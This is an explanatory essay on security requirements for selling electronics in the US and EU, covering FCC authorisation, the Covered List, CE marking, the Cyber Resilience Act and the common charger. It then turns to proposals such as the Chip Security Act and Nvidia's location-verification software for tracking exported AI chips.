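PC makers accepted Microsoft's TPM condition because they needed Windows. Makers of phones, routers and cameras need legal permission to sell in the United States and Europe, which is even harder to do without. That permission used to depend mainly on electrical safety and radio interference. Since 2018, first American and then European authorities have added security conditions, which now affect most connected products. Most of the American conditions exclude equipment because of who made it or where, while the European ones require equipment to be secure regardless of who made it.

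### How the FCC authorises equipment

Nearly all electronic devices give off some radio energy and so need FCC authorisation. According to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), an order adopted in July, the agency could originally act only against people who used equipment that caused interference, many of whom had bought it believing it was legal. In 1968 Congress extended the FCC's power to cover the manufacture, import and sale of such equipment.

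A phone or router, which transmits on purpose, needs certification, a form of type approval. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026) describes the process:

1. An accredited laboratory tests the device and writes a report.
2. The maker sends the report to one of 39 certification bodies, which are organisations that the FCC has recognised.
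3. The certification body approves or refuses the device and sends the file to the FCC, which publishes the parts that are not confidential.
4. The maker marks each unit with an FCC ID, which anyone can look up.

Many devices that do not transmit on purpose, such as computer monitors, need only the maker's own declaration. The maker does not have to use a recognised laboratory, and the FCC keeps no central record of these declarations.

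The laboratories mainly measure radio signals. They do not take a router apart to look for hidden functions, so an ordinary authorisation is weak evidence that the router is secure.

### From radio interference to national security

In 2018 Congress restricted federal purchases of equipment from five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. A later law told the FCC to publish a Covered List of communications equipment that Congress or a national security agency has found to pose an unacceptable risk. At first, the list only barred telephone companies from spending federal subsidies on this equipment, and anyone could still buy it with their own money. The Secure Equipment Act of 2021 addressed this by ordering the FCC to stop authorising listed equipment.

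Makers already had to apply to sell each new model, so Congress did not need to create a new inspection agency. The FCC added a few questions to the application, including whether the equipment was on the list. Hikvision and another camera maker, Dahua, sued. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit left the ban largely in place but found that the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure", which determined some of the banned uses, was too broad.

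The FCC has since extended the system rapidly:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Laboratories that a prohibited entity owns or controls lose recognition |
| October 2025 | FCC bans devices containing listed companies' radio modules, and gains a procedure to stop imports of models it has already authorised |
| December 2025 | Foreign-made drones and their critical components join the list |
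| March 2026 | Foreign-made consumer routers join the list |
| July 2026 | Foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots join the list |
| October 2026 | Ban on listed companies' chips and other digital components takes effect |
| December 2028 | All Chinese test laboratories lose recognition |

The ban on components matters most for chips. A camera from an unlisted company can contain a Huawei processor, and the FCC reasoned that the processor's maker could have hidden something in it. The rule covers any digital component with a timing signal above 9,000 cycles a second, the lowest frequency the FCC regulates, and almost all modern chips are far above that. A device is banned only if the FCC would have refused it had the listed company made the whole device.

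The FCC used the rule within days. *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the agency barred two products containing parts from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. It adds that no central list names every company whose components trigger the ban, so makers have to trace their suppliers' ownership themselves.

Congress had ordered the FCC to refuse listed equipment, but the component rule rests partly on the agency's own reading of older laws. One of them is section 105 of CALEA, the wiretap law, which the FCC had read narrowly just eight months earlier. A court might accept the component rule, since the FCC has express power over devices that can cause interference. But after *Loper Bright*, judges would not have to defer to the agency's view that this power extends to hidden functions in a chip.

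### From named companies to whole categories

The bans on drones, routers, inverters and robots apply without any finding about the company that made the equipment. Thompson Hine (2026), a law firm, explains that an inverter or robot counts as "foreign-produced" unless it meets the Buy American test, which is based on where it was made and where its parts came from. An American company's robot can therefore fail the test because it was assembled in Vietnam.

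Makers can ask the defence or homeland security department for an exemption, but they have to commit to moving production to the United States. That condition makes the bans look like industrial policy as well as security policy. The two can overlap, because a government may reasonably worry about depending on another country's factories, but moving production does not fix security flaws such as a badly written password check.

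The router ban would also have stopped makers from fixing security faults in foreign-made routers that Americans already owned, because the FCC's rules prohibited changes to equipment on the list, including software updates. The FCC had to waive the rule, and the waiver now lasts until 2029.

The bans on whole categories apply to new models, and shops can generally keep selling models the FCC has already authorised. But DroneXL (2026) reports that a June FCC order stopped further imports of some older equipment on the list, although owners could keep using what they had.

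The laboratory rules also became broader. By April 2026 the FCC had denied 23 laboratories recognition or withdrawn it under the 2025 rules, according to an FCC press release (2026). On 29 October it voted to exclude every laboratory in China and other countries that do not give American laboratories equal treatment. *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026) quotes FCC chairman Brendan Carr as saying that laboratories see confidential products months before release and could let insecure ones through.

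Chinese laboratories tested 82% of devices in 2025, while American ones tested about 4%. If the number of devices stays the same, laboratories outside China will have to handle

100 / 18 ≈ 5.6

times as many as they did in 2025. Makers have two years to arrange this. The change should reduce the risk of stolen designs, but it will do less to keep out insecure products unless laboratories also start testing for security.

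### CE marking and Europe's security requirements

In the European Union, a maker that puts the CE mark on a product declares that the product meets every EU rule requiring the mark. For most products, the maker can check compliance itself, without the official approval that cars need. Riskier products may need assessment by a notified body, a testing organisation that a national government has designated. National market surveillance authorities check products on sale and can order a maker to withdraw them.

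Since 1 August 2025, the CE mark on most internet-connected radio equipment has also covered cybersecurity. The equipment must not harm the network, must protect any personal data it handles, and must guard against fraud if it transfers money. These are performance standards, for which European standards bodies have published technical specifications that act as a safe harbour. The European Commission limited that safe harbour, so if a device lets its owner choose not to set a password, its maker also needs a notified body's assessment. V-chip makers had no comparable reason to consider whether owners would leave the feature switched off.

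The radio equipment rules do not apply to a server connected only by cables. The Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, covers wired products and software too. From 11 December 2027, makers will have to design products securely, sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Some products, including firewalls and tamper-resistant microprocessors, will need an outside assessment. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

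Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that this duty covers products sold before the Act, even those the maker no longer supports. The design requirements, however, generally do not apply to products placed on the market before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them.

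The Act requires more of a maker than the Covered List does, because the maker has to consider what could go wrong with its product. The Act also relies heavily on makers' judgement, so a careless company can declare a poor design secure, and an authority may not discover this until after an attack.

### The common charger

Europe used the same system to impose a single charging port. In 2009 phone makers promised the European Commission a common charger, but Apple met the promise with an adapter and kept its own connector. A 2022 directive then required USB-C on phones, tablets, cameras and several other devices that charge by cable from 28 December 2024, and on laptops from April 2026.

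Apple objected that the rule would discourage new designs and create waste as people threw away old cables. It still put USB-C in the iPhone 15 in September 2023, more than a year before the deadline, and sold that version worldwide. When the deadline came, it stopped selling its remaining older models in the EU but kept selling them elsewhere for a time.

The law probably affected when Apple moved the iPhone to USB-C more than whether it did, since Apple already used USB-C in its laptops and some tablets. But a voluntary agreement had failed to change the iPhone in more than ten years. The port was also an easy feature to enforce, because an inspector can see it without opening the box and customers had no reason to defeat it.

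### When one version serves every market

The directive applied only in Europe, but Apple had a commercial reason to follow it everywhere. A maker will normally build a single version if

extra cost per unit × units sold elsewhere < cost of a separate version

Suppose a company sells 20 million phones a year outside Europe, and designing, making and stocking a second version would cost $50 million a year. If a European requirement adds $1 to the cost of each phone, applying it everywhere costs an extra $20 million a year, and the company will sell one version. If it adds $4, the extra cost is $80 million and the company will do better with two. The extra cost also has to include the profit lost when customers who dislike the feature buy another brand. For an AI chip with an operating licence, those lost sales could matter much more than the cost of the circuitry.

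Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the spread of European rules through such decisions the Brussels effect. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Bradford gives five conditions for it:

- The market is too large for companies to abandon.
- The regulator has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- It chooses strict rules, so that a product which satisfies them is also legal elsewhere.
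- The rules protect people who will not move away to avoid them, such as consumers.
- Companies cannot cheaply divide their production or conduct between markets.

The iPhone's port met all of these, but its app store did not meet the last. In 2024 another European law, the Digital Markets Act, made Apple allow rival app stores. Apple did so for users in the EU but kept its old rules in the United States, because software can easily apply different rules in different countries. Hardware can also vary by country. In 2022 Apple removed the SIM card tray from American iPhones but kept it in those sold elsewhere. A security feature that firmware can switch off outside Europe is more like the app store than the port.

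The Covered List cannot have this effect on the companies it names. Apple could comply with the charger rule by changing the port, but Huawei cannot comply by changing its products, because the ban applies to the company itself. Huawei therefore has no reason to redesign its products for American regulators and is better off selling them in other countries.

### Imports, false declarations and missing inspectors

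Market-access rules work best when goods arrive in large shipments from importers who can be fined. Online shopping has made that less common, and nearly 73% of American spending on consumer electronics was online in 2023. The FCC lets people import up to three unauthorised devices of certain kinds for personal use, and lets companies import up to 4,000 units of an unauthorised model for testing and development. It has proposed cutting the 4,000-unit limit to 40 for equipment on the Covered List.

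In July 2026 the FCC told online marketplaces to display the FCC IDs of certified devices. Retailers said they could not reliably check millions of products. The FCC replied that retailers had voluntarily removed three million illegal listings in six months. This weakens the retailers' argument but does not fully answer it, because finding many illegal products is easier than finding all of them. The FCC exempted small sellers, used goods and unchanged old listings. A marketplace that never handles a product has to check only that the ID is valid, not that the ID belongs to that product.

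A valid FCC ID can also rest on a false statement. In February 2024 researchers disclosed that hackers could view video from doorbell cameras made by Eken, a Chinese company. Within weeks, another company, Converge Beauty, obtained new IDs for electrically identical doorbells without submitting new tests. Eken employees signed the application. The FCC later proposed a fine of about $730,000 against Eken for giving false information about its American representative.

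In another case, the FCC alleges that Odyssey Robot falsely claimed to make its drones in the United States. The agency found out only because the company had voluntarily named an American assembler, and the assembler denied doing the work. The FCC has asked whether applicants should list the maker and origin of every component. That would give investigators more to check, though a dishonest company could falsify the list too.

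Small penalties add to the problem. Law360's *FCC Floats $200K In Fines Over 'Covered List' Probes* reports proposed fines averaging $25,000 against eight companies for allegedly ignoring the FCC's questions about restricted devices. A company might prefer to pay that amount rather than answer.

European authorities also have too few inspectors. About 4.6 billion low-value parcels entered the EU in 2024, or more than 12 million a day, and customs officers can open very few of them. The CE mark provides little protection here because a dishonest seller can print it on anything.

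### Equipment that never reaches the market

Some equipment falls outside the European rules because nobody sells it. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products "made available on the EU market", as McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains. A company that designs a chip, installs it in its own data centre and rents out the computing power supplies a service but keeps the chip. The Act would therefore probably not cover an accelerator that Google built only for itself, although it would cover a similar one that Nvidia sold to a European cloud company.

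American law has a broader basis for dealing with this, because the 1968 provision also forbids people to *use* devices that break the FCC's rules. In practice, though, the FCC checks equipment mainly when someone wants to import or sell it. It exempts up to five devices that a person builds for personal use, a sensible allowance for hobbyists that would not cover a data centre with thousands of machines.

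Neither system applies to equipment that stays abroad. The FCC lets importers bring in unauthorised devices solely for re-export, and a Chinese company can sell a product in Brazil without US or EU approval. Export licensing of AI chips does cover some products overseas, but only if they involve American technology or Americans handle them.

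## Proposals to require security features in AI chips, 2024 to 2026

American legislators have chosen to enforce security features in AI chips at the point of export. In 2024 CNAS recommended working towards governance features in every export-controlled data-centre chip, including licences that could slow or stop unauthorised chips. Congress has since moved towards requiring much less. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to show whether chips had ended up in countries such as China, which they might be able to do without adding anything to the chip. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

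### A bill to locate exported chips

The first plan in Congress was closer to the research proposals. In 2025 Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, described a bill to Reuters. It would have regulators write rules for tracking chips after sale and for preventing them from starting up without a valid export licence. Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

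Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have had to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Companies with export licences would have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The department would also have had a year to study further features, including ways to check what a chip was computing and ways to change how an illicitly acquired chip worked, which could have meant disabling it. It would then have had two years to require any it considered appropriate.

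The bill also offered exporters the prospect of looser export controls in return. Its opening section suggests that better detection of smuggling would make this possible, so that more countries could receive larger shipments with less delay. This is a sensible bargain if the checks work, because an official who cannot find out where chips go after sale has to refuse some honest buyers to stop the dishonest ones.

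### What a timed reply can prove

Ping-based location verification, the timed check that limits how far away a chip can be, is the method most closely associated with the bill. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a challenge to a chip whose owner says it is in Johor, just across the Malaysian border. The signed reply arrives after 3 milliseconds, and engineers know that the chip needs at least 1 millisecond to sign. The signal therefore spent at most 2 milliseconds travelling there and back, which puts the chip within

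(300,000 km/s × 0.002 s) / 2 = 300 km

of Singapore. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 2,000 km away. A reply from there would need at least

(2 × 2,000 km) / 300,000 km/s ≈ 0.013 s

or 13 milliseconds, before adding any time for signing. A smuggler would gain nothing by leaving a machine in Johor to forward the challenge to Hainan, because the signal would still have to make the journey.

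Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light in optical fibre travels at roughly 200,000 km per second, so it covers 32 km and back in

(2 × 32 km) / 200,000 km/s = 0.00032 s

or about a third of a millisecond. A short queue at one router can take longer than that. The method therefore cannot reliably distinguish two neighbouring data centres, but an export regulator mainly needs to know which country a chip is in. For that purpose 20 miles is good enough in Johor and poor in a town on the Chinese border.

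The check has two more serious limits. It depends on the chip's secret key, and Voltgrid relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is not. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip, so the result would be the same if a Chinese company rented computing power from a data centre in Johor.

### Nvidia's objection and its own location software

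In August 2025 Nvidia responded to the idea of controls inside its products by saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). It argued that such features would give hackers a way into the chip, and that a secret backdoor is a dangerous vulnerability whatever its builder intended.

That is a strong argument against an operating licence. Whoever can stop a chip remotely can stop whatever depends on it, and so could an intruder who stole that power. Salt Typhoon's pursuit of American wiretap systems showed that foreign intelligence services target access features. The argument is weaker against a timed location check, because a chip that only answers challenges does not let the server control it. The software that sends the answers could still contain a flaw, so some risk remains.

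Nvidia then built location software itself. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, which helps data-centre operators monitor the health and inventory of their GPUs. PC Gamer, citing Reuters, reported that the software could use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to estimate a chip's location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software also uses data from the servers that house the chips.

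Nvidia presented the tool as a service to customers, who could choose whether to install it. PC Guide reports that Nvidia again assured them that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The assurance was partly for foreign buyers. According to The Decoder, China's cybersecurity agency had already questioned Nvidia about whether its products contained backdoors that the United States could use. Nvidia has also released the software as open source, which answers the complaint about secrecy better than an assurance does because customers can read the code.

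### How the bill changed by June 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its own version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. In late June, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered a further revision as an amendment to the House's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment is much longer than Cotton's bill and less strict in most respects.

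| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been diverted to a country of concern |
| Methods | Location verification on every covered product | Audits, company declarations, ping-based checks or others |
| Further features | Commerce must require those it considers appropriate | Commerce may require them |
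| Products | Chips and computers in listed export categories | The same kinds of product, if designed or marketed for data centres |
| Waiver | None | Available if implementation would harm American competitiveness and security |

The amendment's biggest change is its new list of methods. First, an exporter could rely on periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site. Second, an American company, its subsidiary or another entity that the Commerce Department trusts could periodically declare that all the chips were accounted for. The amendment calls this an attestation, meaning a company's statement rather than a signed report from the chip. An American company or subsidiary would also have to certify that it kept continuous control over how the chips were operated, repaired and disposed of. The third method is a ping-based check using software or firmware. The department could also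 approve any other method that demonstrated "with significant confidence" that nobody had diverted the chips.

The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It might demand timed checks from a new cloud company in Malaysia but accept a declaration from an American firm that ran its own data centre in Ireland. This flexibility would avoid burdening low-risk buyers, but the amendment may not create a hardware mandate at all, because no chip would need a new feature if the department accepted audits everywhere. Nvidia already checks some products at customers' sites after shipment, so a lenient rule might change little.

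Rehman criticises the bill for being too weak, the opposite of the industry's complaint. The committee's version, like the June text, calls for "periodic" inspections, and Rehman points out that a data-centre operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment first. Dutch inspectors made surprise visits to tachograph workshops for much the same reason. The Commerce Department could order surprise visits under either text, but neither requires them.

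Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long and suspects that industry pressure extended them. The June text gives the department 210 days to report on possible mechanisms, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finish them. It then has up to two years to assess improvements, and up to another two years after an assessment to require them. The first improvements might therefore arrive four years after the bill became law, compared with three in Cotton's version. That is a long time in an industry that releases a new generation of chips every year or two. But the FCC had to move its CALEA deadlines because manufacturers could not build equipment without a settled technical standard.

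The June text is stricter than Cotton's bill in two ways. Cotton's bill would have required exporters to report credible information that something was wrong. Under the June text, the department could require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after allowing reasonable time for repairs. A chip that stopped replying could trigger a report without any evidence of smuggling. The June text would also let the department collect information for a register of exported chips from anyone involved in their design, manufacture, sale or physical security, whereas Cotton's bill covered only companies with export licences or similar authorisations.

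### Which chips and companies the June text leaves out

The security requirements would exempt companies that only fabricate chips, so they would apply to Nvidia, which designs its chips, but not to TSMC, which manufactures them. The text also excludes ordinary processors, chips that mainly route network traffic, and every chip in the United States. A company in Texas could buy an accelerator with no security mechanism, but could not later send it abroad without one. Chips already abroad would need a mechanism only if they moved to another country or changed hands within the same country. Some chips already in use would therefore stay outside the rule, although the department could still try to verify their locations.

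The requirement covers only products "designed or marketed" for data centres, so a powerful gaming card might meet the performance threshold in the export rules and still be exempt because of how its maker sold it. The Audio Home Recording Act's definition had a similar weakness. The gap for AI chips is probably smaller, because large AI systems need fast links between chips, which gaming cards generally lack. The department must also keep the definition up to date, but only to confine it to data-centre products.

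The waiver responds to the fear that buyers would turn to foreign chips that lack the feature. To grant it, the Commerce Department would have to find that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would also have to find that its other export powers had not adequately dealt with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rule. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Because all these conditions must be met, a complaint from Nvidia about lost sales to Huawei would not be enough.

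### What the Commerce Department could already do

The amendment says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or to require location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. A geofencing mechanism would disable a chip outside an approved area.

These clauses establish only that the bill does not *direct* the department to require a kill switch; they do not forbid the department from requiring one. CALEA, by contrast, bars law enforcement agencies from requiring any specific design of equipment. The amendment also preserves the department's other enforcement powers, so a future administration that wanted operating licences could look for authority elsewhere. A buyer in Malaysia who worries about remote shutdown would have good reason to want a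 clear ban.

Those other powers are broad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department decide which items need an export licence and attach conditions to the licences it grants. It could probably use those conditions to require location checks from buyers in any country where exports need a licence, without waiting for Congress. A new statute would make the requirement general and give the department express authority to impose it, which the FCC lacked for the broadcast flag.

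Companies would also find a chip rule harder to challenge than an FCC rule. Section 1762 of the 2018 Act exempts export regulations from most of the procedures federal agencies normally follow, including the usual route to judicial review, and the June text applies that section to the chip requirements. A company could still argue that the department had acted unconstitutionally or plainly exceeded its powers. But it could not bring an ordinary challenge like the one television makers brought against the digital tuner order, in which a court examined the agency's cost estimates. The June text partly offsets this by requiring the department to consult the public and publish proposed rules first.

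### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Foster, now a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says that Nvidia took a different view in private. In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November, he summed up the company's response to such safeguards as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia never put this in writing. It did not answer the magazine's request to confirm the account, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

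An unwritten remark reported by a supporter of the bill is weak evidence by itself, but this one fits what Nvidia has done. By the time of the association's letter, Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence and confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports. Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling.

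The two claims differ, as that refusal suggests, because locating a cooperative customer's chips is much easier than locating those of a smuggler, who has good reason to tamper with the software or not install it. The association also represents many companies, some of which may have nothing like Fleet Intelligence. Its objection was more reasonable for a 180-day deadline and compulsory location verification on every covered chip than for the June text, under which an exporter might only need an auditor.

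Both versions of the bill limit the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date it becomes law. If ping-based checks were only a research idea on that date, a chipmaker could argue that the department had no power under the bill to demand them. The tool Nvidia has already deployed makes that argument difficult, at least for the chips it supports.

The bill also reflects the security critics' concern. When the department assesses improved mechanisms, it must consider whether they could introduce new vulnerabilities and estimate the cost of defeating them on a large scale. The cost estimate is useful because a mechanism that costs $10,000 per chip to defeat would discourage most smugglers, while one that somebody can defeat once and then disable everywhere for free would hardly slow them down. However, the bill requires this analysis only for the later improvements,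 not for the mechanisms in the first rule.

### The remote-access rule and Nvidia's new condition

In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, introduced a rule requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, countries that it said "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the rule aims to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in third countries.

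Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. US authorities also suspect it of smuggling chips into China. A location check could help with the smuggling but not with the rentals, because the rented servers are where they are supposed to be.

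The rule may have a weaker legal basis than the department's other export powers. A Chinese company that rents a server in Malaysia never receives the chip, so it is unclear whether an export law covers the rental. A licence requirement on the chip itself avoids some of this difficulty, because the chip crosses a border. But when Nvidia said it would follow the rule worldwide, it also supported legislation to give the rule "statutory authorization", which suggests that not everyone agreed the existing statute was enough.

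On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neocloud" providers, newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

Nvidia can impose this condition because these companies need its chips, much as PC makers needed Windows. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region must join the monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status. The licence rule adds to the pressure. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would promise to use the tool if that helped its customers get approval. He also complained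 that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another compliance requirement.

The tool still covers few chips. More than four times as many are estimated to have been smuggled in 2024 and 2025. The requirement does not apply to American cloud companies or to buyers who use their own chips, and a smuggler could pose as either. According to Voltgrid, Nvidia says the signed reports the tool relies on are available only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The older H100 can issue signed reports for other purposes, but many H100s may remain outside the system.

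Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, what happens to a company that refuses, or whether it will share the data with BIS outside audits. These details will determine how useful the tool is. A smuggled chip is unlikely to keep reporting its true position, so the most important signal may be a chip that stops reporting. A broken network connection would look the same, so someone has to find out the cause. If Nvidia waits for the next audit, a smuggler could have months to move the rest of a shipment.

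### The defence bill in December 2026

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In November the Chip Security Act was still one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version. Attaching the Act to the defence bill would greatly improve its chances, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The Act would also get less separate debate, and some opponents objected. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to leave out measures that would harm the AI chip industry.

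Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December, in what Politico called a significant endorsement (quoted in Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills, and that Scott's was the last approval needed.

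The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The United States still allows sales there of the H200, from Nvidia's previous generation, case by case. A ban would probably make smuggled Blackwells more valuable, which strengthens the argument for checking where exported ones go.

Faisal reported on 4 December that legislators expected to release the final defence bill within days. Until they do, people outside the negotiations can't be sure which version of the Chip Security Act it will contain. If legislators keep the June text and the president signs the bill this month, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to issue its first requirement.

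## How the AI chip industry compares with the industries bound earlier

Any rule the Commerce Department writes for AI chips will apply to an unusually concentrated industry. Five companies design the chips that supply most of the world's AI computing power, and Nvidia's chips alone supply about two-thirds of it. By comparison, HDCP had more than 550 licensees, and American regulators once took 133 truck logging devices off their list in a single day. There are therefore few AI chip companies to bind, but one of the five, Huawei, does not need American permission to sell in China, and two others, Google and Amazon, build chips mainly for their own data centres.

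### Shares of computing power

A count of chips is misleading because some are many times faster than others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research institute that tracks AI development, therefore converts them into H100 equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do each second by the number an H100 can do, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* uses the same measure for the last quarter of 2025:

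| Designer | Shipments, in H100 equivalents | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 66% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

These figures are rough. Epoch AI's own estimates are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and it is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon. The table also leaves out start-ups, smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon, and the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves.

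No equally complete figures exist for 2026, but Google has clearly kept pace. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of its TPUs reached 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter. If the whole industry's shipments doubled over those nine months, as the recent trend suggests, Google's share was still

2.0 million / (2 × 4.5 million) ≈ 22%

Huawei remains far behind Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to make 1.5 million chips this year, compared with Nvidia's 6 million. Its best chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so its total output of computing power is roughly 25 times smaller than Nvidia's.

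Manufacturing is even more concentrated than design. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, and three companies make most of the fast memory those chips need. Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

### Four groups of vendors and the enforcement points that reach them

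| Vendors | Export licence | Rule on domestic sales | Purchasing condition | Manufacturing contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporters: Nvidia, AMD | Reaches chips sent abroad | Could reach chips sold at home | Strong, if the big cloud companies insist | Reaches them through TSMC |
| Companies building for themselves: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta | Reaches chips sent to data centres abroad | Misses chips they keep | Weak, because they are their own customers | Reaches them through TSMC |
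| Chinese firms selling at home: Huawei, Cambricon, T-Head, Hygon | Misses them | Only China could impose one | Only Chinese buyers could impose one | Misses chips made in Chinese factories |
| Small entrants, such as Cerebras | Reaches exports above the performance threshold | Could reach chips sold at home | Strong, if they depend on a few large customers | Reaches those that need an allied factory |

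For Nvidia and AMD, an export licence is the simplest enforcement point because the system already exists and officials can attach conditions. For example, Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* mentions that a company exporting the H200 to China has to show that the sale will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. But 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, where export licences do not apply. The June text of the Chip Security Act also exempts chips there.

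The big cloud companies could get the feature into those domestic chips by refusing to buy any without it, much as Verizon did with phones that could not report their location. But Verizon was legally required to locate its callers, and no law gives Microsoft a similar reason to demand location checks on machines in its own buildings.

A rule on sales would probably not cover TPUs that Google makes and keeps, for the same reason that Europe's Cyber Resilience Act wouldn't. The distinction between chips Google keeps and chips it sells is becoming less clear, because Google is starting to supply TPUs to other companies. Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures* that Anthropic will use up to a million of them.

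A condition in TSMC's manufacturing contracts would cover TPUs whether Google sells them or keeps them, because Google has them made through Broadcom, which places the orders with TSMC. None of the earlier mandates could rely on one manufacturer that made nearly every product. TSMC could check that a design contains the required circuits, but it could not judge the firmware well, because the designer can write and change it later. Taiwan's government would probably also have to agree, and the June text exempts companies that only fabricate chips.

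The manufacturing route also depends on TSMC knowing who its customers are. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a critique of the Chip Security Act by the Washington think tank CSIS. Huawei now relies on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. The United States and its allies limit SMIC's output by restricting exports of advanced chipmaking machines, but those restrictions cannot put a security feature into the chips SMIC does make.

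Small entrants are easy to reach but may find compliance expensive. CSIS estimates that location checks would need 100 to 500 trusted servers around the world, at a cost of up to $12.5 million a year. If each vendor had to run its own network, the cost to Nvidia would be

$12.5 million / 6 million chips ≈ $2 per chip

while a start-up selling 10,000 chips a year would pay

$12.5 million / 10,000 chips = $1,250 per chip.

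A shared network would remove most of this disadvantage. Few start-ups get as far as selling chips anyway, because designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million. Nvidia has already absorbed one that did, Groq, in a $20 billion deal.

### China's response to the H20

American chip companies warn that they will lose buyers to competitors if their products contain tracking features. The closest thing to a test of this claim came in China in 2025, and it involved a feature that Nvidia said did not exist.

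Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export limits and began shipping it to China in February 2024. The chip has about 15% of an H100's computing power. The US government blocked sales in April 2025 and then reversed its decision. Within weeks of the reversal, in July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in the chip. The regulator cited claims from American experts that the H20 could reveal its user's location or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor.

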